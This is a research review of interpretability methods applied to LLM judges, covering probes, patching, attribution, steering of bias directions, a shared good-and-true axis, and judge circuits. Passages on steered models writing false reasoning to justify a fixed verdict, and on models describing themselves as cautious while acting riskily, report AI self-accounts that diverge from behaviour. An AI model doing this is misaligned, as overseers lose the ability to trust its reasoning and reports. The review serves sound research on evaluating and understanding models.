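It would also be useful to train a classifier on the same human labels without access to the judge's activations. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) show how well such a classifier can perform in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers. They then embedded the texts with a separate OpenAI model, without using the judges' activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the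 difference between the two answers' embeddings.

Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed a check on new pairs. One of these separates concrete, measurable processes from flexibility and uncertainty. With length held constant, all three judges tended to prefer the concrete answers, while people tended to prefer the flexible or uncertain ones. Together, the 32 features predicted the judges' verdicts with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Features from a small network trained on those verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84.

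Wedgwood and colleagues thus predict a judge's preferences fairly well from text alone. Their result shows what the preferred answers have in common, but it isn't evidence of how the judge computes its preferences. An embedding classifier trained on LLMBar's human labels would show how much of the 0.686 depends on this judge and how much any good text encoder would provide.

### Interventions on position and length

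Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of the 50 judges. To find where the verdict forms, they ran each judge on a pair of answers and again with the two answers swapped. At each of ten depths, they copied the residual stream from the swapped run into the original run, at the position where the judge gives its verdict. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders changes its verdict from "A" to "B" when the answers swap, so copying the whole state at the last layer must flip the verdict. The informative measure is therefore the shallowest depth at which copying flips the verdict on most pairs. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network.

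The lens could not read the verdict until about 0.91 of the model's depth, and patching worked at an earlier layer than reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. A middle layer can therefore contain information that determines the verdict and that later layers can use, even though the output matrix cannot yet translate it. These depths are approximate because each judge contributed only 8 to 12 pairs. Patching also transfers the whole activation, so its success doesn't show whether quality, length or position decided the verdict.

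The evidence on position bias is more specific. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked attention heads by their contribution to the bias and ablated the highest-ranked ones, which reduced it by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51 per cent. Swapping two answers changes only their position, and nobody can construct such a clean contrast for quality. These results therefore come closer to showing causal use than the study's results on quality do.

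Position also affects some pairs much more than others, and the activations encode part of this variation. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes on four judges to predict, from a single order, whether swapping the answers would change the judge's preference. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, the AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, which was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a classifier combining the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and its initial choice. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, and they did not test whether the judge uses it.

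Length bias lies largely along a direction in the residual stream. Mukherjee and Sitaram projected the direction given by a length probe's weights out of the activations. The bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with people stayed the same.

The unchanged agreement bears on why the judge in the opening example encoded the right preference but gave the wrong verdict. If the judges take quality into account but give length more weight, removing length should let quality decide more verdicts, and agreement should rise. It didn't, which suggests that later layers make little use of the information the probe finds. But the projection may have removed some information about quality along with length, since the two are correlated, or gains on some pairs may have cancelled out losses on others.

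In another test, steering along the bias directions flipped about 67 per cent of verdicts. Directions taken from one judge could also shift another judge's score. Both results show that these directions can influence a judge's output, but not that judges use them when they aren't being steered.

### What direct logit attribution misses

Interventions are expensive because each one needs a new run of the model. Direct logit attribution is a cheaper method that estimates every component's contribution from a single run. The final residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote, so the judge's lead for "A" over "B" is also a sum:

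lead = Σ_k (w_A − w_B)·c_k / σ

Here c_k is the output of component k, w_A and w_B are the vectors (with any learned scaling folded in) that turn the final state into scores for the two tokens, and σ is the normalisation factor, held at its value in that run. A component's attribution is its term in the sum.

Each term counts only what the component adds directly to the output. Suppose an early attention head writes along a direction at right angles to w_A − w_B, and a later MLP reads this direction and adds 3 to the lead for "A". Attribution gives the head 0 and the MLP 3. Ablating either one removes that increase, because the MLP has nothing to read without the head.

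Across the components of the 41 judges, the rank correlation between attribution and the effect of ablation was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 in 95 per cent of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and causal effect at layer 18. Mukherjee and Sitaram trace the mismatch to indirect effects, which made up 82 per cent of the biased effect they measured and ran more through MLPs than through attention. A researcher who used attribution to find the source of a judge's bias would often pick components that pass the bias on to the output and miss the ones that introduce it.

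*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found similar mismatches in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Across 45 components involved in answering multiple-choice questions, total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat". One attention head acted mostly through later heads that select the correct letter.

Ablation can also underestimate how much a component contributes. *The Hydra Effect* describes a model in which, after one attention layer was ablated, a later layer contributed more and partly made up for the loss, so direct effects were often larger than ablation effects. A low correlation between attribution and ablation therefore doesn't mean that attribution is wrong wherever they disagree, since ablation may have underestimated a component that the model ordinarily uses.

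The attribution method also gave low correlations in the reward models, at 0.32. An earlier calculation from stored activations gave about 0.97, but a check with random heads showed that this figure was an artefact.

### When a probe beats the verdict

The advantage of probes varies widely between benchmarks. For the table, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on the same 50 judges for each of eight collections. The length-only classifier uses only the lengths of the two answers, and they call its accuracy the surface-confound score.

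| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
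| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the one-order verdict on all eight, by 0.117 on average. Averaging the verdict over both orders gives 0.048 of that gain without a probe or labels. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the lens probe is no better than the averaged verdict.

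The surface-confound score predicts the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and it does not change after adjusting for the judges' accuracy. Scores from one run predicted the gains in a second run with a correlation of 0.95. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, that probing is worthwhile when the score is above about 0.75.

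They attribute the pattern to the judge's output. When the longer response isn't the better one, length bias makes the verdict less accurate and leaves more for a probe to recover. But a high score also makes the probe's task easier. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the human label with 0.98 accuracy. Once those features are removed from the activations, the probe is only 0.086 above its shuffled control. The correlation is useful for deciding when to train a probe, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from an assessment already present in the judge.

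Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the prediction that the probe's advantage would disappear when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no second answer that could differ in length or position. They used two collections of answers in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 human scores each. On Samiksha, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judge's score and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judge's score and −0.053 for the probe.

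As predicted, the probes gave no advantage, but this result is less informative than it seems. The judges' own scores were almost unrelated to the human ones, so there was no working verdict for the probes to match. With 80 scores, a probe could also easily miss a moderate signal. Subjective rubrics are generally hard for LLM judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks and found that, on such rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58 to 66 per cent as much.

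LAGER and the probes from Haldar and colleagues had an advantage when scoring single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram accept that poorly calibrated score probabilities, as well as length and position, are a source of error at the output.

The length bias behind the largest gains may also be less common in the strongest models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier models. The 0.456 on LLMBar is an average over open models, many of them small, so it is weak evidence about the best current judges.

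Labels from a probe can also help train other models. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference labels for LLMBar pairs. On held-out pairs, the model scored 0.463 when trained on a judge's verdicts, 0.787 when trained on labels from a probe on the same judge, and 0.825 when trained on human labels. The probe also needed some human labels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also checked whether encoding and influence are correlated across judges. The depth at which patching first flips a judge's verdict had almost no correlation with how much that judge gained from a probe (0.06, p = 0.73). This fits their view that the two are separate, but it is a weak test. With 39 judges and imprecise depths, it could miss a modest correlation, and an early decision may not depend on quality at all. Their conclusion doesn't rest on this figure. They state that their probes establish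 decodability and their interventions establish causal influence, but that neither establishes that a judge used the probe's direction to form its verdict.

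## Steering experiments on judges' biases and on a shared axis for good and true

Mukherjee and Sitaram located position and length bias largely by ablating parts of the judges they studied. For several other biases, the causal evidence comes mainly from steering. Steering establishes causal influence, but how strongly it supports causal use depends on which direction researchers add, how much of it they add, and what else changes along with the score.

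### Cues that lower a judge's score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cues that do not change an answer's content. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made altered copies of each answer. Some copies only added a label or note, such as "GPT-2:" at the start, or a remark at the end that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, that its author is an extremist, or that no human has reviewed it. Others added citation marks or changed the length or tone. Each kind of cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, and seven judges scored all the copies from 1 to 10.

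Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points in GPT-4.1, the least affected judge, and by 0.94 in Qwen3 14B, the most affected. Favourable cues had little effect, and even the five kinds that tended to raise scores added at most 0.24 points on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Xu and colleagues examined most closely, notes about reviewers' disapproval lowered the average from 5.84 to 4.28, and notes about their approval also lowered it, to 5.38.

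To check that the notes don't change the quality of an answer, the researchers had graduate students compare the two versions for four of the cues. The average rating of overall quality was between 2.96 and 2.99, on a scale where 3 means equal. But the students saw both versions side by side, and the judge sees only one. A judge that can't tell whether an answer about medicine is right might reasonably give some weight to what reviewers thought of it. The difference in activations would then reflect a lower estimate of the answer's quality rather than a bias.

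### Steering towards the biased score and back

Xu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token before the score. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and subtracted the activations without the cue from those with it. They summarised these differences as a unit vector in several ways, including the first principal component and a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers than an average. Another method used the weights of a classifier that separates unbiased inputs from strongly displaced biased ones. At layer 25, the first principal component accounted for 39 to 47 per cent of the variance in the differences, and the first five for 83 to 89 per cent, so each bias involves several directions, of which the first component is only the largest.

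Because the pairs are selected by their change in score, each activation difference contains whatever changes the score, as well as the judge's representation of the cue. Near the last layer, where the activations have to encode the score, a lower score alone would produce a consistent difference.

Xu and colleagues applied the usual steering, h → h + αu, at one layer to answers without a cue. They measured its effect by the Wasserstein distance between the scores before and after steering, which is the average number of points the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When every score falls, the distance equals the fall in the average score. The table gives the distance for Llama 3.1 8B.

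| Unfavourable cue | The cue itself, in the text | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' disapproval | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| No human revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering also worked in reverse. Subtracting the direction from answers that had lost points for carrying a cue closed 52 to 62 per cent of the gap to their original scores, across the three cues tested. When the researchers estimated the direction on some answers and tested it on others, it closed 45 to 54 per cent. Having a language model rewrite the answers to neutralise the cue closed only 9 to 15 per cent.

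The comparison with random directions shows that not every disturbance of this size lowers scores, but it can't rule out that a bias direction owes its whole effect to a slight overlap with the direction that lowers the score most. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction. If the effect of steering were proportional to the cosine with the score-lowering direction, a direction with a cosine of 0.17 would have 11 times the effect of a random one, which is the largest ratio in the table.

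Xu and colleagues recognised this and ran a better control, replacing each cue's direction with those of other cues. The replacements had about 40 to 45 per cent of the original effect. Each direction therefore includes something specific to its cue, along with a shared part that also lowers scores. The shared part might represent bias in general or the judge's ordinary way of giving a low score. Steering with a direction computed from correct and incorrect answers, without any cues, would help distinguish these possibilities. If it lowered scores as much as the bias directions did at the same strength, the steering results would be weak evidence about bias in particular.

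The reverse experiment doesn't remove this ambiguity. The researchers ran it on answers whose scores had fallen, and any direction that raises scores will bring those scores closer to their original values.

### Strengths from 2 to 76

The best strength for a method and cue ranged from 2.19, at layer 7, to 75.75, at layer 31. This is partly because residual-stream activations usually grow with depth, and larger activations need a stronger push. Xu and colleagues chose the strength that shifted the scores most, provided that at least 93 per cent of outputs were valid scores and that steering preserved the order of the scores at least as well as the cue itself did. Since the shift almost always grows with the strength, the search ended close to the greatest strength these limits allowed. This helps explain why steering had about twice the effect of the real cue in every row of the table.

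The figure of 3.43 for reviewers' disapproval comes from steering at layer 31, the last in Llama 3.1 8B. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow that layer, so steering there changes the probabilities of the score tokens almost directly. A different direction for the same cue, added at layer 15 with a strength of 5.70, moved scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66 from the note itself. This smaller result is better evidence that the judge's ordinary computation responds to the direction, because half of the network still had to process the change. Steering didn't reproduce the note's effect exactly, since the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.63 after steering and 0.51 after adding the note.

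Xu and colleagues say they established "interventional sufficiency", meaning that pushing activations along the direction is enough to produce biased scores. They don't claim that a cue ordinarily acts through this direction, and they name path patching and causal tracing as tests that could show this. The missing experiment is the reverse mediation test, which would keep the note in the text but set the projection u·h back to its value without the note. Reverse steering is similar, but it subtracts the same amount for every answer, however much the note had moved that answer's activations.

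The same directions also helped predict failures. A logistic regression on the projections at every layer predicted whether the judge would take at least one point off an answer. Trained on six benchmarks, it reached an AUC of 0.82 on three others. GPT-4o mini, given only the text, reached 0.62 on those three and 0.63 on the whole test set. The regression is a useful warning system for a developer who runs a fixed judge. The comparison is weaker evidence that the activations contain information the text doesn't, because GPT-4o mini wasn't trained on the task. Most of the cues follow fixed templates, which a simple classifier trained on text could probably learn to recognise.

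### An axis for what is good and what is true

Bias directions concern one kind of error in one kind of judgement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue more broadly, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, that models represent how good something is and whether they accept it as true on a single axis. They call this the Valence-Assent Axis and argue that it also influences the reasons a model gives. They studied eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

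They began by giving the model statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and having it answer A to support the statement or B to oppose it. They chose 134 statements so that the model supported about as many as it opposed, took the activations at the last token, and computed the first principal component. At layer 28 of the 48 in Qwen2.5 14B, this axis explained 26.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer. They chose this layer because the axis computed from A-or-B answers agreed best there with one computed from ratings between 0 and 9.

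They then steered along the axis in other tasks. In all eight models, steering towards "support" made the models judge news headlines as more positive. The answers there were M and N, so the axis doesn't merely promote the letter A. In another test, Qwen2.5 14B chose between two words in an otherwise meaningless prompt. Steering affected the choice when one word was positive and the other negative, as in "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.80), but not when both were neutral, as in "apple" and "banana" (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). The neutral pairs are a more informative control than a random direction because they use the same direction at the same strengths, which shows that the effect depends on what the options mean.

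For truth, Lu and colleagues asked models whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, and computed a separate axis from the answers "right" and "wrong". In Qwen2.5 14B, the activations' projections onto the two axes had a correlation of 0.995, which the paper calls near-perfect alignment. The axes themselves are much less alike, with a similarity of 0.64 (and only 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B). Projections can correlate strongly even when the axes differ. In the two-number judge, for example, a and b are at right angles, yet their values correlate perfectly. Similarly, if the activations fall into a "right" group and a "wrong" group, any axis that runs roughly from one to the other will order the statements in nearly the same way. A similarity of 0.64 is still far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the axes do share a real component.

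### Reasons that fit the verdict

Lu and colleagues also tested how steering affects written reasoning. They asked models to think before answering, and steered them along the axis either towards the true answer or away from it. When they steered Qwen2.5 14B to accept that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that i comes before h in the alphabet and concluded that the statement was right. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed the differences between the animals when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

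A second language model, DeepSeek R1, labelled the reasoning, and its labels agreed well with those of two experts on a sample of 120. Steering against the truth raised the odds of reasoning that gets the facts wrong but still leads to the answer given, relative to sound reasoning. On the alphabet task, the fitted log-odds changed by 2.37 per unit of steering, so going from no push to the full push multiplied the odds by e^2.37, or about 11. On factual questions, the full push multiplied them by about 19.

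Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis subordinates reasoning, so that the model builds a rationale for a verdict the axis has already fixed. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. The intervention adds the axis at every position in the sequence, so it is still steering the model while the model writes its reasons. Writing that i comes before h already means accepting a false claim, and steering may make each such step more likely separately, without any earlier verdict. Steering only the tokens of the question would distinguish the two explanations. The odds of correct reasoning followed by a contradictory answer also rose, by a factor of about 8 on the alphabet task, and in those cases steering changed the answer but not the reasoning.

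### Value, or a readiness to say yes

In nearly all of these tasks, the positive end of the axis means both a favourable evaluation and an affirmative answer ("support", "positive", "right" or "yes"). The axis could therefore represent value or a general readiness to agree. The exception is the task of choosing between two isolated words, which has no claim to agree with, and its result favours the value interpretation. But "correct" and "incorrect" also express agreement and disagreement, so reporting pairs such as "gain" and "loss" separately would strengthen the evidence.

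The axis seems to follow the model's answer more closely than the truth. On the alphabet task, it predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones in seven of the eight models. In Gemma 2 9B, the AUC was 1.00 for the model's answers and 0.71 for the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B was the exception, with 0.94 for the model's answers and close to 1 for the correct ones. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent, and expect it to have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which offers nothing to accept or reject.

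Reversing the question would distinguish value from assent. Suppose a researcher asks the model whether a headline is negative while steering it towards the positive end of the axis. "Yes" should become less likely if the axis represents value, because the model would then rate the headline as better, but more likely if the axis represents assent. Asking whether the headline is positive can't distinguish the two, because "yes" should become more likely in either case. With a model acting as a judge, the researcher could ask whether an essay is good and, in a separate run, whether it is poor. Other research has found that a direction that predicts a model's preferences between tasks also separates true from false statements, and this finding has the same ambiguity.

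### Probes for moral concepts

A similar question about moral judgement is whether a direction represents something moral or just approval. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests this in 14 models, using pairs of statements that are moral, normative or merely descriptive. It measures the gap between the model's evaluations of the two versions in each pair. Adding one step of a "stance" direction, three quarters of the way through the network, raised the evaluation of both versions by 40 to 240 per cent of that gap, for all three kinds of pair in every model. The stance directions computed from moral pairs and from normative pairs were also similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. The direction evidently represents approval in general, though a study that steered only on moral statements could have mistaken it for a moral direction.

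The same study computed another direction, for the category of a statement. Steering with this direction raised the probability that the model would complete "is a matter of" with a moral word by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the prompts contained no cue words, it also lowered the model's evaluation of every kind of pair. So representing something as a moral matter can control how the model classifies it without making the model approve of it.

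In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared linear probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty, in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Each probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at its best layer. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic, when each of these had its own matched neutral sentences. The moral directions therefore share a component, but it could represent emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually emotional too. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control for this has yet to be run. The study describes how the model organises these concepts but does not establish whether its moral judgements depend on them.

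As a check, Reblitz-Richardson contrasted each of the unrelated concepts with the same set of neutral sentences. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts, so the shared contrast alone had produced a common axis. Lu and colleagues compute each axis from favourable and unfavourable answers, so some of the similarity between their axes may also come from the form of the tasks.

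*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests behaviour by steering with directions for individual moral concepts and, separately, with the combined directions of selected sparse-autoencoder features. It chooses the layer where the output changes most regularly with steering strength. This is a sensible way to find an intervention that works, but it favours layers where steering succeeds, so the evidence has to come from examples that were not used to choose the layer.

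### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a direction's meaning can change when a researcher changes the steering strength. All these studies assume that it stays the same. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including negative sentiment, at four different strengths. At each strength, the vector promotes only the task assigned to that strength. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

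In both experiments the model processes the added vector in a highly nonlinear way. The results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. A researcher who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one strength would have found that it steers sentiment and missed the other three effects.

Hewitt searched for vectors with this strange property, so the result may not apply to a difference between average activations, which comes from what the model does on real text. Hewitt sees no reason to regard averages as more natural, partly because trained vectors steer better. But better steering doesn't settle whether the model uses a direction, since directions found by distributed alignment search can also have large effects because of dormant parts of the network. Hewitt accepts that the experiments don't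 rule out some directions being truly linear, but they do show that linearity has to be tested in each case.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial test. In 97 per cent of their configurations, the shift in scores never shrank as the steering strength grew, so the bias directions at least don't start to affect the score differently within the range the researchers searched. The regular responses that Lu and colleagues found are less informative, because the researchers defined the range of strengths as the longest one over which the model's average response kept moving in the same direction.

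### Saying one thing and doing another

Steering along a direction can also change a model's self-reports about a disposition without changing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they either answered questionnaires about themselves or made risky choices. One choice task was to decide how many cards to turn over, and the other was to decide how far to pump up a balloon, with a growing chance of losing everything.

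They built directions from four kinds of material: instructions for the task, the model's own choices, descriptions of people who take risks, and broad personality profiles. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the average effect of eight random directions by at least 3.5 standard deviations. A case is one combination of a method, a model, and a task or questionnaire.

| Source of the direction | Cases with an effect on choices | Cases with an effect on self-report |
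|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Median within the control range |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Task instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on choices came from surface features of the wording. One instruction, for example, told the model to flip as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such features, mostly ones about quantity, the instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on choices, while the directions built from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent. But the directions built from choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other choice task.

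The directions for self-report and for choices were nearly perpendicular, and the researchers could combine them freely. Adding a direction of each kind shifted self-reports and choices the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or as less cautious while taking less, in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

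The Valence-Assent Axis comes from opinions the model states, and Lu and colleagues tested it mostly on other statements. The risk-taking results are a reason not to assume it would control what a model chooses when it has to act. For the same reason, a direction that changes the score a judge writes may not change which answer it picks from a pair.

### What a convincing steering test needs

Steering comes closer to showing causal use if the push stays within the model's normal range. Raw strengths such as 2.19 and 75.75 can't show this, because the activations vary more along some directions, and at some layers, than others. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore measure the push in units of that variation:

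h → h + ασu

Here σ is the standard deviation of the projection u·h over a sample of activations, so α = 1 moves the activation by one standard deviation. They used α = 1 for their main results and repeated the comparison at strengths from 0.5 to 8, with random directions matched at each strength. Testing several strengths guards against the effect Hewitt demonstrated. A shift of normal size along one direction can still produce an unusual activation if everything that usually varies with that direction stays fixed.

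The effect should also be specific to the concept. The minimum control is to steer along random directions, and a stronger one is to use directions for closely related concepts, such as another cue, general approval, or the tendency to say yes. Steering should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often makes models markedly worse overall, and recommends measuring the damage on small versions of standard benchmarks and on high-quality text. Without such checks, a judge that gives low scores because steering has confused it would look like one that has become strict.

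Steering in opposite directions should have opposite effects, and researchers need to check each direction separately. Kocielnik and colleagues measure the difference between the outputs at +α and −α, which can be large even if only one of the two pushes had an effect. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses a stricter rule, requiring a step up and a step down to move the score in opposite directions, each by at least a tenth of the pair's gap.

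Finally, the effect of steering should agree with what happens when the concept changes naturally. Let x be an answer and x′ the same answer with a note about disapproving reviewers. The note moves the activations along u by

δ = u·h(x′) − u·h(x)

and steering the original answer by exactly δ should then lower the score by about as much as the note does, if the note acts mainly through u. Suppose the note moves the activations by 6 units and costs the answer 1.7 points. If a push of 6 units costs 1.5 points, the direction could carry most of the effect. If the same loss takes a push of 60 units, the note must act mainly through something else.

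When the steering strength for each answer is δ, steering becomes activation patching along u, and the change in score is the indirect effect from mediation analysis. This test works better for biases than for quality, because a researcher can add a note without changing the answer.

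## A circuit shared by ratings and yes-or-no verdicts

Gemma 3 12B read two descriptions of the same scene, a boy jumping into a lake, and rated their similarity 3 out of 5. When asked whether the descriptions were similar, it answered "No". In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) look for where in the computation such answers diverge. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale. A judge with a single internal estimate of similarity would give both if its threshold for "Yes" were above that estimate.

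Feldhus and colleagues propose that the model computes one judgement in components shared by ratings and yes-or-no verdicts, and that later components turn it into a digit or a word. They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the later parts Task Formatters. To test this, they trace the verdict back to the input, rather than starting from a probe or a direction. They are looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the output.

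### Tracing a verdict back to the input

The researchers tested five open models on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how helpful a chatbot's answer is (RewardBench) and how positive a Yelp review is. Each task had one version that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and another that asked for a label, usually "Yes" or "No".

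The method needs matched pairs of prompts with the same template and number of tokens but opposite correct verdicts. One pair might contain a five-star review and an equally long one-star review. Matching the lengths rules out the length bias found in other judges, but the two texts still differ in topic and wording. Averaging over a hundred or more pairs cancels differences unrelated to the verdict, but not those correlated with it, such as the angrier vocabulary of one-star reviews.

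One prompt in each pair is called clean and the other corrupted. The output of interest is the expected rating, and an edge is a connection from one component, the sender, to a later one, the receiver. Patching every edge separately would take too long, since the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidates. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each one instead:

score(S → R) = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

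Here ∇R is the gradient at the receiver, or how much the expected rating would change per unit change in the receiver's input. If the sender's output differs by 1.5 units between the prompts, and the rating rises by 0.4 per unit in that direction, the edge scores 0.6 rating points. One backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers. Unlike direct logit attribution, the score includes effects that pass through later layers. Feldhus and colleagues use a position-aware version, which also scores the edges that attention creates between tokens.

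The estimate assumes that the slope measured on the corrupted prompt stays constant between that prompt and the clean one. Suppose a receiver outputs max(0, s − 1), where s is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Restoring s to 3 raises the output by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate gives the edge a score of zero. Attribution rankings therefore need to be checked with real interventions.

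For this check, Feldhus and colleagues ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored the k highest-scoring edges to their clean values, and measured

recovery = (Y_k − Y_corrupted) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupted)

This is the indirect effect from mediation analysis as a share of the total effect, with the restored edges as the mediator z. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in the median pair, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. The method failed for Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and worked only partly for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiNLI and Yelp.

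In Gemma 3 27B, restoring five edges was enough to recover the rating on RewardBench. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this small number to a few edges deep in the network. The number is limited evidence about how the model judges, because restoring the last connections before the output would recover the rating regardless of how the earlier layers had reached it.

### The components that both formats use

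The researchers traced one circuit for ratings and another for labels on the same texts, then took the intersection to isolate the shared evaluator. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, 3 were in both, 9 were only in the rating circuit, and 5 were only in the label circuit.

The location of these heads fits the proposed sequence poorly. If the model judged first and formatted afterwards, we would expect the shared heads to come before the format-specific ones. Instead, the three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while most of the format-specific heads are in layers 6 to 27. The shared heads also mostly forward information from the end of the question to the position of the answer, which seems more like output than evaluation. The similarity task fits the sequence better. It has 10 shared heads out of 25, and the earliest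 of these, in layer 20, responds to words that set the second sentence apart from the first. The middle layers also contain shared MLPs.

The two circuits might overlap only because any question requires the model to read a prompt and produce an answer. Feldhus and colleagues therefore traced circuits for two sets of factual questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuit for checking claims contained 71 to 92 per cent of the shared evaluator, depending on the settings. In Qwen2.5 7B, it contained 36 to 64 per cent, but the circuit for questions that combine several facts contained 76 to 90 per cent. Random sets would contain about 5 per cent. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that combining facts also involves evaluation, but it seems at least as likely that much of the "evaluator" helps the model answer questions of any kind.

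### What the random control supports

If the shared evaluator is a separate module for judging, removing it should destroy judgement and leave knowledge mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues set the components common to the grammar, inference and similarity tasks to zero and tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they removed the same number of heads and MLPs at random, three times. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after removing the evaluator, and the average after random removal is in brackets.

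| Model | Components removed | Clinical knowledge | True-or-false claims | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (56) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
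| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |

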